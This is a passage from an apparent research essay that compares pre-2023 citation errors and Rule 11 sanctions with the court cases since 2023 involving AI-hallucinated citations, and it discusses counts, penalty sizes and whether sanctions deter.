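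Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of claims misreport their source in some way, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. The estimate for major errors, where the source does not support the claim at all, is 8.0%. One early study gave the example of papers stating that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, but citing sources that never mention the syndrome. The estimate for minor errors is 7.8%. The same early study found "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. Lawyers routinely quote one decision quoting another and say so, which nobody regards as an error, so the figure for major errors is more useful for law.

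Estimates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Differences in judgement between raters also contribute, but apparently only modestly. In the seven studies that measured agreement between raters, it averaged 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Baethge and Jergas found no upward or downward trend across four decades. They suggest that their estimate may be one of the last to be largely unaffected by AI.

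Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had put the total error rate much higher, at 25.4% across 28 studies (Jergas and Baethge, 2015, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*). The figure was higher because some studies had counted errors per claim but divided by the number of references, not because people cited less accurately then. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, 1.56 times on average in the studies that recorded it. If a set of papers has 100 references, 156 claims citing them and 25 errors, the error rate is 25% by reference but 16% by claim. When Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing numbers of claims and reanalyzed the 28 older studies, the total fell to 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction and got 14.5%, compared with 24 errors per 100 references under the old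 method.

Technical errors are even more common in medical references. *Citation accuracy* (2026), a summary of this research, describes a 1985 study of six journals that found bibliographic errors in 24% of references and classed 8% as major because they prevented readers from identifying the source. A 2008 review covering more than 27,000 references reported a median error rate of 38%, with individual studies ranging from 4% to 67%. I expect much of the gap between 38% and 1.3% arises because the medical researchers checked references systematically, while Liu and colleagues checked only those an AI agent had flagged. Lawyers may also be more careful than doctors about volume and page numbers, since a judge may want to look up the case.

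The same summary describes a 2021 study in which Pavlovic and colleagues asked researchers whose biomedical papers were frequently cited to verify what later articles had said about those papers. In the larger of its two rounds, 10.3% of 4,912 citations were inaccurate. The most common error, at 38% of the inaccuracies, was crediting a paper with a finding it did not contain. Between a fifth and a quarter of the inaccuracies repeated a mistake from an earlier article. People made these errors without language models, so when a lawyer today cites a real case for something it never held, the error alone is poor evidence that AI was involved.

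These percentages don't transfer directly to law. Lawyers write briefs to argue for a client, so they have a reason to stretch a holding, but opposing counsel has a reason to look the case up, and it is hard to guess which effect is stronger. What a case stands for is also more open to dispute than the number of patients in a trial, so legal raters might agree less often. Liu and colleagues had a second expert review 40 of their misrepresented holdings and found 95% agreement, but a model had written those holdings to be wrong, and real lawyers' exaggerations are likely to be subtler. The medical reviews also don't show how often people invented sources. A reference that nobody can identify might be fabricated, but in 1985 it was far more likely to be garbled.

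A legal version of the medical studies would be fairly cheap. Two readers would compare each citation in a random sample of older briefs with the opinion it cites, and record separately any opinions they could not find. If about 8% of the citations misrepresented their source, as in medicine, a sample of roughly 700 citations would measure the rate to within two percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider if errors cluster in particular briefs.

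## Finding the sanctions for bad citations before 2023

No one seems to have counted the errors in a random sample of older briefs, but judges sometimes wrote about bad citations they noticed. Those decisions are the next best evidence, and in the US federal courts many of them apply Rule 11. The rule changed substantially in 1983 and again in 1993, and each change affected how many sanctions there are to find.

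### Three versions of Rule 11

Under the original Rule 11 of 1938, a lawyer's signature certified that there was "good ground" for a pleading, such as a complaint or an answer. A judge could discipline the lawyer only for a willful violation. Lawyers seldom invoked the rule. According to *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, Rule 11 motions appeared in 19 reported cases between 1938 and 1976, and courts imposed sanctions in three.

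The 1983 version of Rule 11 required anyone signing a court filing to first make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Judges applied an objective test, so a lawyer's sincere belief was no longer enough. Sanctions were mandatory ("shall impose") once a judge found a violation, and they could include the opponent's legal fees. From 1983 to 1989, trial judges imposed sanctions in 379 reported cases. More litigation and more published opinions may explain some of the increase over the years before 1983, but probably not most of it.

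The best figures on the 1983 version come from the Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991). The center, which does research for the federal courts, searched the computerized dockets of five trial courts. The cases dated from January 1987 onwards (June 1988 in Eastern Michigan), and the search ended in mid-1990.

| Trial court | Civil cases filed | Rulings on Rule 11 sanctions | Rulings imposing sanctions | Median fees awarded to opponent |
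|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 10,776 | 168 | 44 (26%) | $2,750 |
| District of Columbia | 11,695 | 109 | 22 (20%) | $3,776 |
| Northern Georgia | 11,809 | 167 | 42 (25%) | $1,601 |
| Eastern Michigan | 10,946 | 134 | 41 (31%) | $1,000 |
| Western Texas | 10,102 | 191 | 56 (29%) | $1,542 |
| Total | 55,328 | 769 | 205 (27%) | |

These courts imposed sanctions about once for every 270 cases filed. The opponent nearly always started the process, and judges raised the matter themselves in only 67 of 1,264 instances. Of the 205 rulings that imposed sanctions, 169 awarded fees to the opponent and 18 included a fine payable to the court. Awards to opponents ranged from $10 to $50,000. One ruling led to a lawyer being suspended from practice.

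The center did not count how many of these sanctions punished bad citations. The closest information is in the full report of the study, Wiggins and Willging's *Rule 11*, which lists the reasons for sanctions in civil rights cases. In 20 of the 34 instances where the sanctioned side had a lawyer, the only reason was an inadequate inquiry into the law. That usually seems to have meant a claim with no legal basis, not a faulty citation, though one judge did admonish a lawyer for presenting no legal authority at all for a claim. Complaints, which usually cite few cases, were also the most frequent target of Rule 11 motions. Sanctions for bad citations were probably a small part of the 205.

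In the center's survey, 80% of the judges who responded wanted to keep the 1983 version, but the committee that drafts the federal civil rules rewrote it. The committee thought that the rule gave lawyers little reason to drop an argument once it had become untenable, and that paying the opponent's fees had become the normal sanction. The 1993 version made sanctions optional, limited them to what deterrence requires, and introduced the 21-day withdrawal period. In its official note, which Crushendo's *Rule 11* reproduces, the committee predicted fewer motions. The center's figures end in 1990, too early to test that prediction.

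The 1993 note also discouraged judges from acting on their own, advising them to demand an explanation unprompted only where the conduct was "akin to a contempt of court" (Rodriguez, *Harboring No Hallucinations*, 2026). After 1993, an opponent who found a bad citation had to give its author a chance to withdraw it, and judges had reason to hesitate before acting on one they found themselves. Recorded sanctions could therefore have fallen even if lawyers kept filing the same number of bad citations.

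### Altered quotations

The clearest older example of a doctored quotation is in *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. U.S.* (2003), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. In the underlying dispute over customs duty refunds, the Court of International Trade ordered the government to respond to a motion "forthwith". Mikki Graves Walser, a Justice Department lawyer, filed the response 12 days later, and the court struck it as late. She asked the court to reconsider, arguing that "forthwith" had no uniform definition, and quoted earlier decisions to support this.

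Walser had trimmed two of the quotations. She quoted a passage from a Second Circuit decision, *McAllister Brothers*, without the next sentence, which quoted the Supreme Court's 1900 decision in *Dickerman*. There the Court had reported a definition under which "forthwith", in matters of court practice, usually means within 24 hours. She also quoted Justice Thomas as writing that the Court had never undertaken to define the word, but cut his citation of *Dickerman* and the phrase that limited his remark to one shipping statute. The cuts left out the one definition that would have defeated her argument. A checker would have had to read the text around the quoted words to catch this.

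The trial judge first called the omissions an intentional attempt to mislead the court. After hearing Walser's explanation, the judge declined to find bad faith and issued a formal reprimand under that court's own Rule 11. The Federal Circuit affirmed the reprimand. She paid nothing, though a published reprimand can harm a lawyer more than a small fine.

Twelve years later, the Federal Circuit objected to another quotation in *ClearCorrect v. ITC*. The International Trade Commission, a government agency, had altered a passage from a Senate report in a way that helped its position. Above the Law's *Judge Loses Patience With Government's Sloppy Work* (2015) describes the rebuke from Chief Judge Sharon Prost, who had also sat on the *Precision* panel. The Second Circuit similarly admonished a lawyer in 2013 for misleading ellipses, a decision Castel cited in *Mata*. Walser's formal reprimand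 was the heaviest penalty of the three.

### Omitted and misdescribed authority

Courts disagreed about whether Rule 11 covered lawyers who omitted unfavorable decisions or overstated favorable ones. Schroeder (1986) wrote the best-known opinion refusing to punish either fault, in *Golden Eagle Distributing Corporation v. Burroughs Corporation*. Golden Eagle had sued Burroughs over a computer system, and a judge had transferred the case from Minnesota to California. Burroughs's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, argued that California's time limit for suing applied and had run out.

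A transferred case normally keeps the law of the state where it started. The firm relied on an exception that it attributed to *Van Dusen v. Barrack*, a Supreme Court decision that had mentioned the possibility of such an exception without deciding whether it existed. The firm also cited a California decision, *Seely*, against one of Golden Eagle's claims, but did not mention three later decisions that the trial judge, William Schwarzer, considered adverse.

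Schwarzer found both faults misleading and ordered the firm to pay $3,155.50 in fees. He accepted that a lawyer could properly argue for the *Van Dusen* exception, but objected that the firm had presented it as existing law instead of asking the court to extend the law. He held the firm responsible for knowing about the three missing decisions because Shepard's, the citator, listed them as distinguishing the case the firm had cited.

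The Ninth Circuit reversed. Schroeder had "no quarrel" with a duty to state the law honestly, but she argued that it did not belong in Rule 11. In her view, the rule required a reasonable basis for the motion as a whole, not an accurate description of each argument. The 1983 version made sanctions compulsory, so a lawyer who lost a close dispute over what a precedent meant could automatically owe money and suffer damage to their reputation. Judges would also have to research whatever the parties had left out. Schwarzer's reading covered earnest lawyers who merely exaggerated as well as dishonest ones, and she added that separate ethics procedures already dealt with dishonesty.

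Some of her colleagues dissented from the court's refusal to rehear *Golden Eagle Distributing Corporation v. Burroughs Corporation*. They treated the same passages as misrepresentation and accused the panel of distorting what Schwarzer had done. Schwarzer later became director of the Federal Judicial Center, which published its study of Rule 11 during his tenure.

After *Golden Eagle*, overstating a real case no longer violated Rule 11 by itself in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, as long as the motion had some merit. A search there for sanctions under the 1983 version of the rule would therefore find few instances of misrepresented authority, even if lawyers had filed many.

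Other appeals courts were stricter. Litigation and Trial (2012), a legal blog, contrasts *Golden Eagle* with *Jorgenson v. County of Volusia* (1988), in which the Eleventh Circuit upheld sanctions on a lawyer who had failed to cite adverse precedent. The difference may be that the proceeding in *Jorgenson* was *ex parte*, so the judge heard only one side and no opponent could supply the missing cases. Schroeder cited a 1985 Seventh Circuit decision, *Rodgers v. Lincoln Towing*, as a proper use of the rule. The lawyer there had taken a superficially plausible position that ignored contrary Supreme Court authority. An omission was therefore most likely to cost a lawyer money when the missing case defeated the whole argument.

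Sanctions for citing overruled decisions are harder to find. The nearest example is the 1993 admonishment over a vacated decision, which Castel also cited in *Mata*. In most such cases, the opponent probably ran a citator, pointed out the later ruling and won the argument, so the judge had little reason to do more.

### Invented authority

There is even less evidence about wholly invented authority. Liu and colleagues give one example, the 2009 order from Puerto Rico in *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, which they describe only as discussing a made-up citation. They don't report who made it up, whether anyone called it a mistake, or what the judge did about it. The order is one instance of an invented citation, but it isn't evidence of the usual penalty. They identify it by its docket entry, with no reporter or Westlaw number, so a search of published opinions might well miss it.

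In a decision on FindLaw, a New York court suspended an experienced lawyer for two years, starting in August 1999, because she had fabricated a set of motion papers to placate a dissatisfied client. Although she did not invent case law, her suspension suggests that a lawyer caught deliberately inventing legal documents could expect far worse than the reprimand Walser received.

The precedents cited in later AI decisions also give clues about the earlier record. In *Mata*, Castel needed older authority for what the two lawyers had done. Besides the ellipses and the vacated decision, he considered whether they had forged a judge's signature or a court's seal, and decided that they had not. He presumably would have cited an earlier sanction for citing a nonexistent case if he had known of one. Its absence is some evidence that such decisions were scarce or hard to find, though it reflects only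 one judge's research for one order.

Self-represented litigants may have produced other examples, since many of them had neither legal training nor a research database. In 22 of the 54 civil rights cases with sanctions in the five-district study, the judge penalized someone without a lawyer. The usual reason was again an inadequate inquiry into the law, a category that would cover both an invented case and a hopeless claim. The article *Pro Se Litigants* describes how courts also varied in applying the rule to people without lawyers. A judge who made allowances for such a litigant might have ignored a citation to a case that could not be found.

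### How to search for older cases

The Federal Judicial Center also reviewed published opinions from 1984 to 1989, and its review shows how much reading such a search takes. Its researchers searched Westlaw for opinions that mentioned Rule 11, using both Westlaw's subject codes and the plain text, and law students read every result. Only 835 of the 1,731 trial court opinions (48%) and 346 of the 959 appellate opinions (36%) dealt with Rule 11 sanctions, even though "Rule 11" is a distinctive phrase.

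Invented citations are harder to search for because judges had no standard term for them before 2023. One method is to search for phrases people use when they can't find a case. FBT Gibbons' *Are You Hallucinating?* recounts that Avianca's lawyers told the court they had "been unable to locate most of the case law cited". Similar phrases include "could not find", "does not exist" and "no such case".

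Searching for these phrases alone also brings up cases about missing witnesses and lost files. A searcher can exclude many of those by requiring the phrase to appear in the same sentence as "citation", "case" or "authority". An end date of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, excludes most of the AI cases. The search term "fake cases" is less useful than it sounds. Rodriguez points out that the law professor Frank Partnoy used it in 2005 for imaginary precedents that parties to a contract might agree to follow.

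The searcher should then repeat the search in briefs, because opponents often point out bad citations that the judge never mentions. The searcher should also apply the traceability test to each result, since many apparent inventions will turn out to be typing errors. For the rest, the docket may contain the lawyer's explanation. The searcher can also start from the decisions about AI fabrications and trace the precedents they cite back to earlier ones.

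### Why the search undercounts

The published reporters often omit judges' written orders. The Federal Judicial Center found only 66 published opinions on Rule 11 from the five districts between 1983 and 1989, though judges there wrote 456 in the shorter period of the docket study. A search of the printed reporters would have found fewer than one in seven. Publication was also uneven, with two federal trial districts accounting for 38% of all published Rule 11 opinions nationwide. Today's databases contain many unpublished orders, so a search of more recent years should find a larger share, but how much larger is unclear. The reprimand in *Precision* was in an unpublished opinion and became widely known because Walser appealed.

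Many complaints about a filing never produce a decision. In 342 of the 1,264 instances in the five districts (27%), the underlying issue had been resolved or the case had ended without a ruling on sanctions. Judges could also admonish informally, and in the center's survey they rated this as more effective than Rule 11 against groundless litigation. In the same survey, 69% said they had imposed no Rule 11 sanctions on their own initiative in the past year.

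Lawyers fix some errors before anyone rules on them. Kirkland & Ellis discussed one of its three missing decisions in its reply brief, after the opponent had raised it. The 21-day withdrawal period has encouraged such corrections since 1993, and after a successful withdrawal the judge has no reason to write about the error. In *Mata*, the attorneys defending the sanctioned lawyers accidentally listed three of ChatGPT's fake cases in their brief's table of authorities, then noticed and corrected the mistake themselves. Castel called it innocent and mentioned it only in a footnote.

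Judges could also mistake an invented case for a typing error. Before 2023, a judge who could not find a cited decision had good reason to suspect a wrong digit, which was far more common than an invented case. The judge could ignore the citation and decide the motion on the remaining authorities. A judge who did mention the problem in the opinion might write only that the citation appeared to be incorrect, so a later searcher could not tell whether the case existed.

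Because of these gaps, the record probably misses nearly all ordinary citation errors and a smaller, unknown share of invented cases. Judges had almost no reason to write about a wrong page number, but an invented case would have been worth an opinion if the judge had recognized it as invented.

### How often, and how heavy

The five-district figures give a rough upper limit on how often federal judges sanctioned bad citations under the 1983 rule. By mid-1990, judges in those districts had imposed sanctions for all causes about once per 270 cases, and sanctions for bad citations must have been rarer, probably much rarer. For invented authority, the single example in *Gonzalez-Ayala* gives only a minimum. The known instances are rare, but we can't calculate a rate from them.

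Penalties were usually mild. Courts that objected to altered quotations or an undisclosed vacated decision mostly issued a rebuke, an admonishment or a reprimand. In the late 1980s, the median Rule 11 award for any cause was $1,000 to $3,776, or roughly $2,500 to $9,500 in 2023 prices. Rodriguez reports a similar range of individual fines in the AI cases, $250 to $7,500, though a fee award compensates the opponent as well as punishing the lawyer. Kirkland & Ellis, which had cited only real cases, avoided paying $3,155.50 on appeal, which is about $9,000 in 2023 prices and more than the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*.

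## Counting the AI cases and their sanctions since 2023

No one seems to have kept a running list of bad citations before 2023, but several researchers and both big legal databases now track the AI-related ones. Charlotin's list is still the largest. He includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content and discussed AI use in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which he calls a judgement call.

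An entry need not involve a lawyer, a sanction or a citation. The oldest dates from April 2023, and *Mata* is the fifth. In the oldest, Brazil's top electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a request to intervene in a case. The request came with a "fable" he had co-written with ChatGPT. The second is an Australian appeal by a man without a lawyer, who cited authorities that the judges called fictitious. Another concerns an incident in Manchester that a legal newspaper reported, and it is unclear whether any court issued a formal decision.

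Charlotin also lists a January 2026 decision, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, in which the court warned a plaintiff without determining whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin notes that his own citation-checking software found at least two. But the list leaves out fake citations that no judge noticed, and it generally leaves out those that a judge noticed without suspecting AI.

### How fast the list has grown

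In early June 2025, Charlotin's database had 149 entries, 39 of them new in May. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 on December 29, with roughly 90% of the decisions written that year. The database showed 1,455 entries in May 2026. In October, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list and found 2,184 entries.

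| Date | Entries | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | 149 | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Demir gives a slightly later October total of 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. If Charlotin has kept adding about five a day, the list would have reached roughly 2,450 by early December 2026.

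The daily averages suggest that growth sped up during 2025 and then leveled off, but they may reflect how many cases Charlotin had time to add as much as how many arose in the courts. He told Bloomberg Government that he was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, and that it was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

The totals also mix new decisions with old ones that Charlotin found late. The list now has 1,264 decisions from 2026 and 939 from earlier years, but it held only about 712 when 2025 ended. About 230 of the 939, nearly a quarter, were therefore missing at the time. The counts for recent months will probably also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

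### Lexis, Westlaw and Canada

Lexis and Westlaw attach a warning to any opinion that discusses or cites suspected hallucinations. UNC Law Library counted the warnings on June 5, 2026, and compared them with Charlotin's US entries from the start of that month.

| Collection | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, US entries | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
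| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three federal figures are within about 12% of one another, while Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. State decisions are probably harder to find, and Charlotin also accepts tips from readers. The Lexis and Westlaw figures come from searches for the exact wording of each service's warning. Westlaw changed its wording in spring 2026, and the librarian at UNC noticed only because a search alert stopped working. Lexis was replacing its own warning as he wrote, and its count of 889 includes only opinions with the old warning.

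*Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, from the University of Illinois Chicago Law Library, reports a separate count of 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. The rate rose from about one case a day to nearly two and a half.

The Canadian count uses a different method, which makes it more useful for comparison with human error. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched public decisions for discussion of AI and for the language judges use when they cannot verify an authority. The search found 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 10, 2026, which flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases. Seven of the decisions date from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026.

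In 82 of the 111, the court found or presumed that AI had produced the citations. In the other 29, about a quarter, no one established the source. Charlotin's rules would exclude many such decisions. Some of the 29 may involve citations that people garbled without AI, though a judge may also have seen no need to ask about AI. Running the same search for years before 2023 would give Canada a baseline, but Macintosh Zheng does not report one.

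The figure of 211 is a minimum, because 54 of the decisions mention fictitious cases without identifying them. Macintosh Zheng is developing a commercial-style checking tool, CaseCheck, so he has some interest in the problem looking large, but others can verify his method and totals.

### Who files them

People without lawyers accounted for 885 of Charlotin's 1,492 US entries (59%) in October 2026, by Vaquill AI's count. The share was about 58% a year earlier, though the list has since grown several times over. In Canada the share is higher, at 87 of 111 decisions (78%), perhaps partly because Macintosh Zheng's search covered many administrative tribunals, where people often appear without a lawyer.

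He argues that these litigants turn to AI because they cannot afford a lawyer, and that they are not careless, since they have no reason to suspect a neatly formatted list of cases.

The most detailed study of cases involving lawyers is Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. She downloaded Charlotin's US entries on October 9, 2025, kept 114 cases involving lawyers or paralegals, and looked up the firms. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 had 2 to 25 lawyers. Together these make up 90% of the firms and offices, but not necessarily 90% of the cases, since some cases involved more than one firm. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

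The 90% figure does not show that solo lawyers are more likely than big-firm lawyers to file fake citations, because the study has no count of filings by firm size. Pfefferkorn points out that small practices dominate the American legal profession. Big firms may also have more people to check a brief before it is filed. The offending lawyer represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35, and plaintiffs' work may be more common in small firms.

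Most orders do not identify the software. Of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that did, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools. A year later Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 of 587 US lawyer entries. In roughly 30 to 40 of those, or about a quarter to a third, the tool was a product sold to lawyers.

### What courts do about it

Most entries end without anyone paying. In *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026), Jukka Ruohonen searched the outcomes of 719 entries and found warnings in about 28% and fines in about 19%. Of 51 US fines, most were below $5,000 and a few exceeded $20,000. Among 50 entries dated January 9 to 23, 2026, 20 ended in a warning alone, 16 of them to people without lawyers. Only five included an order to pay, and nine list no outcome.

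Lawyers fare somewhat worse. By Vaquill AI's count, 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries (27%) record a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. The dollar amounts include both fines and awards of the opponent's legal fees, which can be much larger than the fines.

Rodriguez separates penalties from fee awards. His tables cover federal Rule 11 cases against lawyers up to November 21, 2025, and list 43 in which the court imposed a sanction. In 31 of those, the lawyers owed a penalty, usually payable to the court. The median total penalty per case was $2,000, and the most common amount was $1,000. Eight cases had fee awards of a stated size, from $1,485 to $85,567.75. The largest was in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, where a lawyer had misused AI across four related cases.

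Other sanctions in the tables include compulsory training, letters to clients, referral to disciplinary authorities and removal from the case. Some of these were later reversed. In *Mavy*, an Arizona social security case, a magistrate judge imposed a long list of sanctions in August 2025. The court reversed them all, then reinstated two on other grounds: striking the brief and revoking the lawyer's permission to appear in that court.

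The largest penalties, at least, grew in early 2026. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, lawyers filed appeal briefs in the Sixth Circuit that cited fake cases and misdescribed the trial record. The court ordered each of them to pay $15,000 in punitive sanctions, UIC Law Library reports. They also had to pay double costs and more than $30,000 toward their opponents' legal fees. The court stressed that it had needed to check every citation.

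Two federal courts in Alabama imposed sanctions that were harsher in some respects. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, the court suspended a lawyer from practicing before it for three months and awarded more than $47,000 in fees. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, the court awarded more than $55,000 and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice. UIC Law Library chose these cases because they were noteworthy, so they are a poor guide to the typical penalty.

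The indefinite suspension that the Supreme Court of Ohio imposed on the Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson on November 24, 2026, also can't be treated as a penalty for fake citations alone. Wilson had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city, and a federal judge had ordered her to pay $7,500. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), that suit was one of five client matters in the disciplinary complaint. Another had ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment for a couple she had represented in a dispute over a roof.

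Some courts imposed no sanctions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which a Seventh Circuit judge complained of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and wanted sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

### Does candor explain the difference?

Judges often say that a lawyer's behavior after being caught affected the penalty. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh $2,500 over a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief was part of an appeal against sanctions on her colleague. One of the five misstatements was that a decision had reversed sanctions, when it had upheld them.

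Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". Judge Elrod and her colleagues checked the summaries on three of the free websites Hersh had named and found none of the quotations. Hersh admitted using AI only when the court asked directly, and then said it had only helped to organize her arguments. The court did not believe her. It wrote that it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if she had accepted responsibility.

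The court also cited its own 2007 standard, under which an admonition may be enough if the misconduct was unintentional, it was a first offense, and the lawyer had already recognized it and apologized. A Texas magistrate judge had earlier found Hersh's conduct in another case reckless but declined to fine her. So even in *Fletcher*, candor was only one of the considerations.

A lawyer in *LeTennier* told a New York appeals court that 90% of his citations were accurate. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, reports that he had cited many of the 23 fake citations after learning of the problem. The table compares this case with others in which the lawyer's response is on record.

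| Case | Faults | Response once challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building Initiative* (2025) | Nonexistent and irrelevant cases | Took corrective steps and proposed more | No sanction |
| *Flowz Digital* (2025) | One nonexistent case, others off point | Admitted it and pleaded good-faith reliance on Lexis's AI tool | $3,500 and a report to the state bar |
| *Mattox* (2025) | 14 invented cases and 14 other faults in 11 filings | Admitted at a hearing that he had used ChatGPT | $6,000 among three lawyers, plus $23,495.90 in fees |
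| *Fletcher* (2026) | 16 fabricated quotations, five misstatements | Blamed free websites | $2,500 |
| *LeTennier* | 23 fake citations | Cited more fakes and defended the brief | $5,000 |
| *Safe Choice* (2025), Wilson's case | Four nonexistent cases, seven misdescribed | Filed 1,395 pages of other cases | $7,500 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Numerous fake authorities | Deleted the fakes but kept the legal claims they supported | $110,204.38 in penalties and fees, and dismissal of the suit |

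The sanctions at the two ends of the table match the lawyers' candor well, but those in the middle do so less consistently. The lawyer in *Flowz Digital* admitted one fake case and paid $1,000 more than Hersh did. In *Mattox*, the lawyers still had to pay for their opponents' work despite the admission. Fee awards mostly depend on how many hours the other side spent. An apology does not reduce the hours already spent, but a long cover-up adds more, so dishonesty can increase the award even if the judge is only compensating the opponent.

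Whether a lawyer is sanctioned also depends on where the case is heard. In the Second Circuit, judges who consider sanctions on their own initiative must find bad faith. A lawyer representing Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former attorney, filed a motion there that cited three nonexistent cases. Cohen had supplied them, and the lawyer assumed that another attorney had found them. The judge called this "extreme carelessness" at most, which fell short of bad faith, and imposed no sanction. Most federal appeals courts ask only whether the lawyer behaved reasonably, so the same facts might well have led to a financial penalty in Texas.

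Neither Charlotin's database nor Rodriguez's tables record candor, so it is hard to test its effect across many cases. Most of the evidence comes from judges explaining their own decisions, including the Ninth Circuit in *Lnu v. Blanche*. I trust those explanations on the direction of the effect but less on its size, because judges have good reason to mention a lawyer's evasiveness but may write nothing when they accept a correction.

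### Heavier than before 2023?

Penalties for misquotation do seem heavier when AI is involved. Walser, the government lawyer in *Precision*, received a reprimand but no fine, while Hersh paid $2,500. However, there are important differences between the cases. Walser selectively trimmed real quotations, whereas Hersh's quotations did not exist and her explanations made matters worse.

Sanctions for misrepresented authority show a similar contrast. Kirkland & Ellis ultimately paid nothing for its overstated argument in *Golden Eagle*. In December 2025, an Illinois state court ordered a law firm and one of its lawyers to pay $59,500 in fees over a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority. The court found 14 misrepresented legal propositions in the brief and considered them blatant fabrications. State courts apply their own rules, so this does not show that Rule 11 has become stricter, but comparable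 sanctions are hard to find in the earlier record.

Wholly invented cases offer no usable comparison, because the penalty in *Gonzalez-Ayala*, if there was one, is unknown.

The AI penalties look ordinary compared with Rule 11 sanctions in general. The eight fee awards in Rodriguez's tables have a median of about $5,700. In the five trial courts studied by the Federal Judicial Center, median awards in the late 1980s were worth roughly $2,500 to $9,500 in 2023 prices. The largest award there, $50,000, would be about $125,000 in 2023 prices, more than the total in *Couvrette*. Courts were already willing to order large payments for baseless lawsuits, and they now sometimes order them for bad citations.

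The form of the sanction has changed more than its size. In the five-court study, opponents started nearly all the proceedings and usually received their fees. In the AI cases, judges usually raise the matter themselves and impose a fine. This is partly because the 1993 amendments made payment to the court the normal form of monetary sanction. However, Bloomberg Government reports that the biggest sums now arise because opposing lawyers have realized they can ask for their costs.

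### Whether sanctions deter

Many judges think sanctions don't deter lawyers from filing fabricated citations. In May 2025 a federal court in Indiana fined a lawyer $6,000 for nonexistent citations in three briefs and said that earlier penalties on other lawyers "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem was getting worse despite news stories, training and warnings from judges. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

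The rising totals don't necessarily mean that lawyers are becoming less careful with AI, since they may also be using it more. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms said they used generative AI at work. If the number of AI-assisted briefs tripled while the share with fake citations halved, the number of briefs with fake citations would still rise by half. Nobody has counted AI-assisted briefs, so we can't tell whether anything like this has happened.

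Counting only lawyers' cases helps a little in judging whether sanctions deter, because lawyers are the people most likely to hear about them. Pfefferkorn had 114 US lawyer cases in October 2025, Elrod reported 239 in February 2026, and Vaquill AI found 587 in October 2026. Their definitions differ slightly, but lawyer entries appear to have grown by about one a day between the first two counts and one and a half a day between the last two. UNC's figures for June suggest that the pace peaked in the spring and has since eased. This slowdown can't be credited to the larger penalties of early 2026, because the period is too short and the figures depend too much on one man's collecting.

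Rodriguez uses a standard theory of deterrence, in which a punishment works if it is certain, severe and swift. Sanctions for fake AI citations are not very certain. Even among US lawyers whose cases reached Charlotin's list, about one in four has a recorded payment, and lawyers whose fake citations went unnoticed paid nothing. Some of the other cases are still pending, so the true share will be somewhat higher. A busy lawyer who saves several hours on every brief might accept a small chance of losing $3,000, although a public order can also drive away clients and damage the lawyer's reputation.

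Sanctions can also be slow. Wilson received her federal penalty in October 2025 and agreed to pay it at $250 a month. According to Court News Ohio, she had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. Her Ohio suspension came about a year and a half after the city first asked the federal court to dismiss her client's suit.

Sanctions might still deter the lawyers who receive them. Only five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, but nearly all of those cases were less than a year old, so most of the lawyers had had little time to reoffend. One of the five, a family-court lawyer, appeared in four cases within 30 days, probably too quickly for the first order to have had much effect. A better test would follow sanctioned lawyers for several years and compare their later filings with those of similar lawyers who received only a warning.

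Deterrence faces a more basic obstacle among people without lawyers, because many of them go to court once and do not read sanctions orders against strangers. If they don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, the threat of a fine gives them no reason to check whether a cited case exists.

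## Separating more errors from more detection

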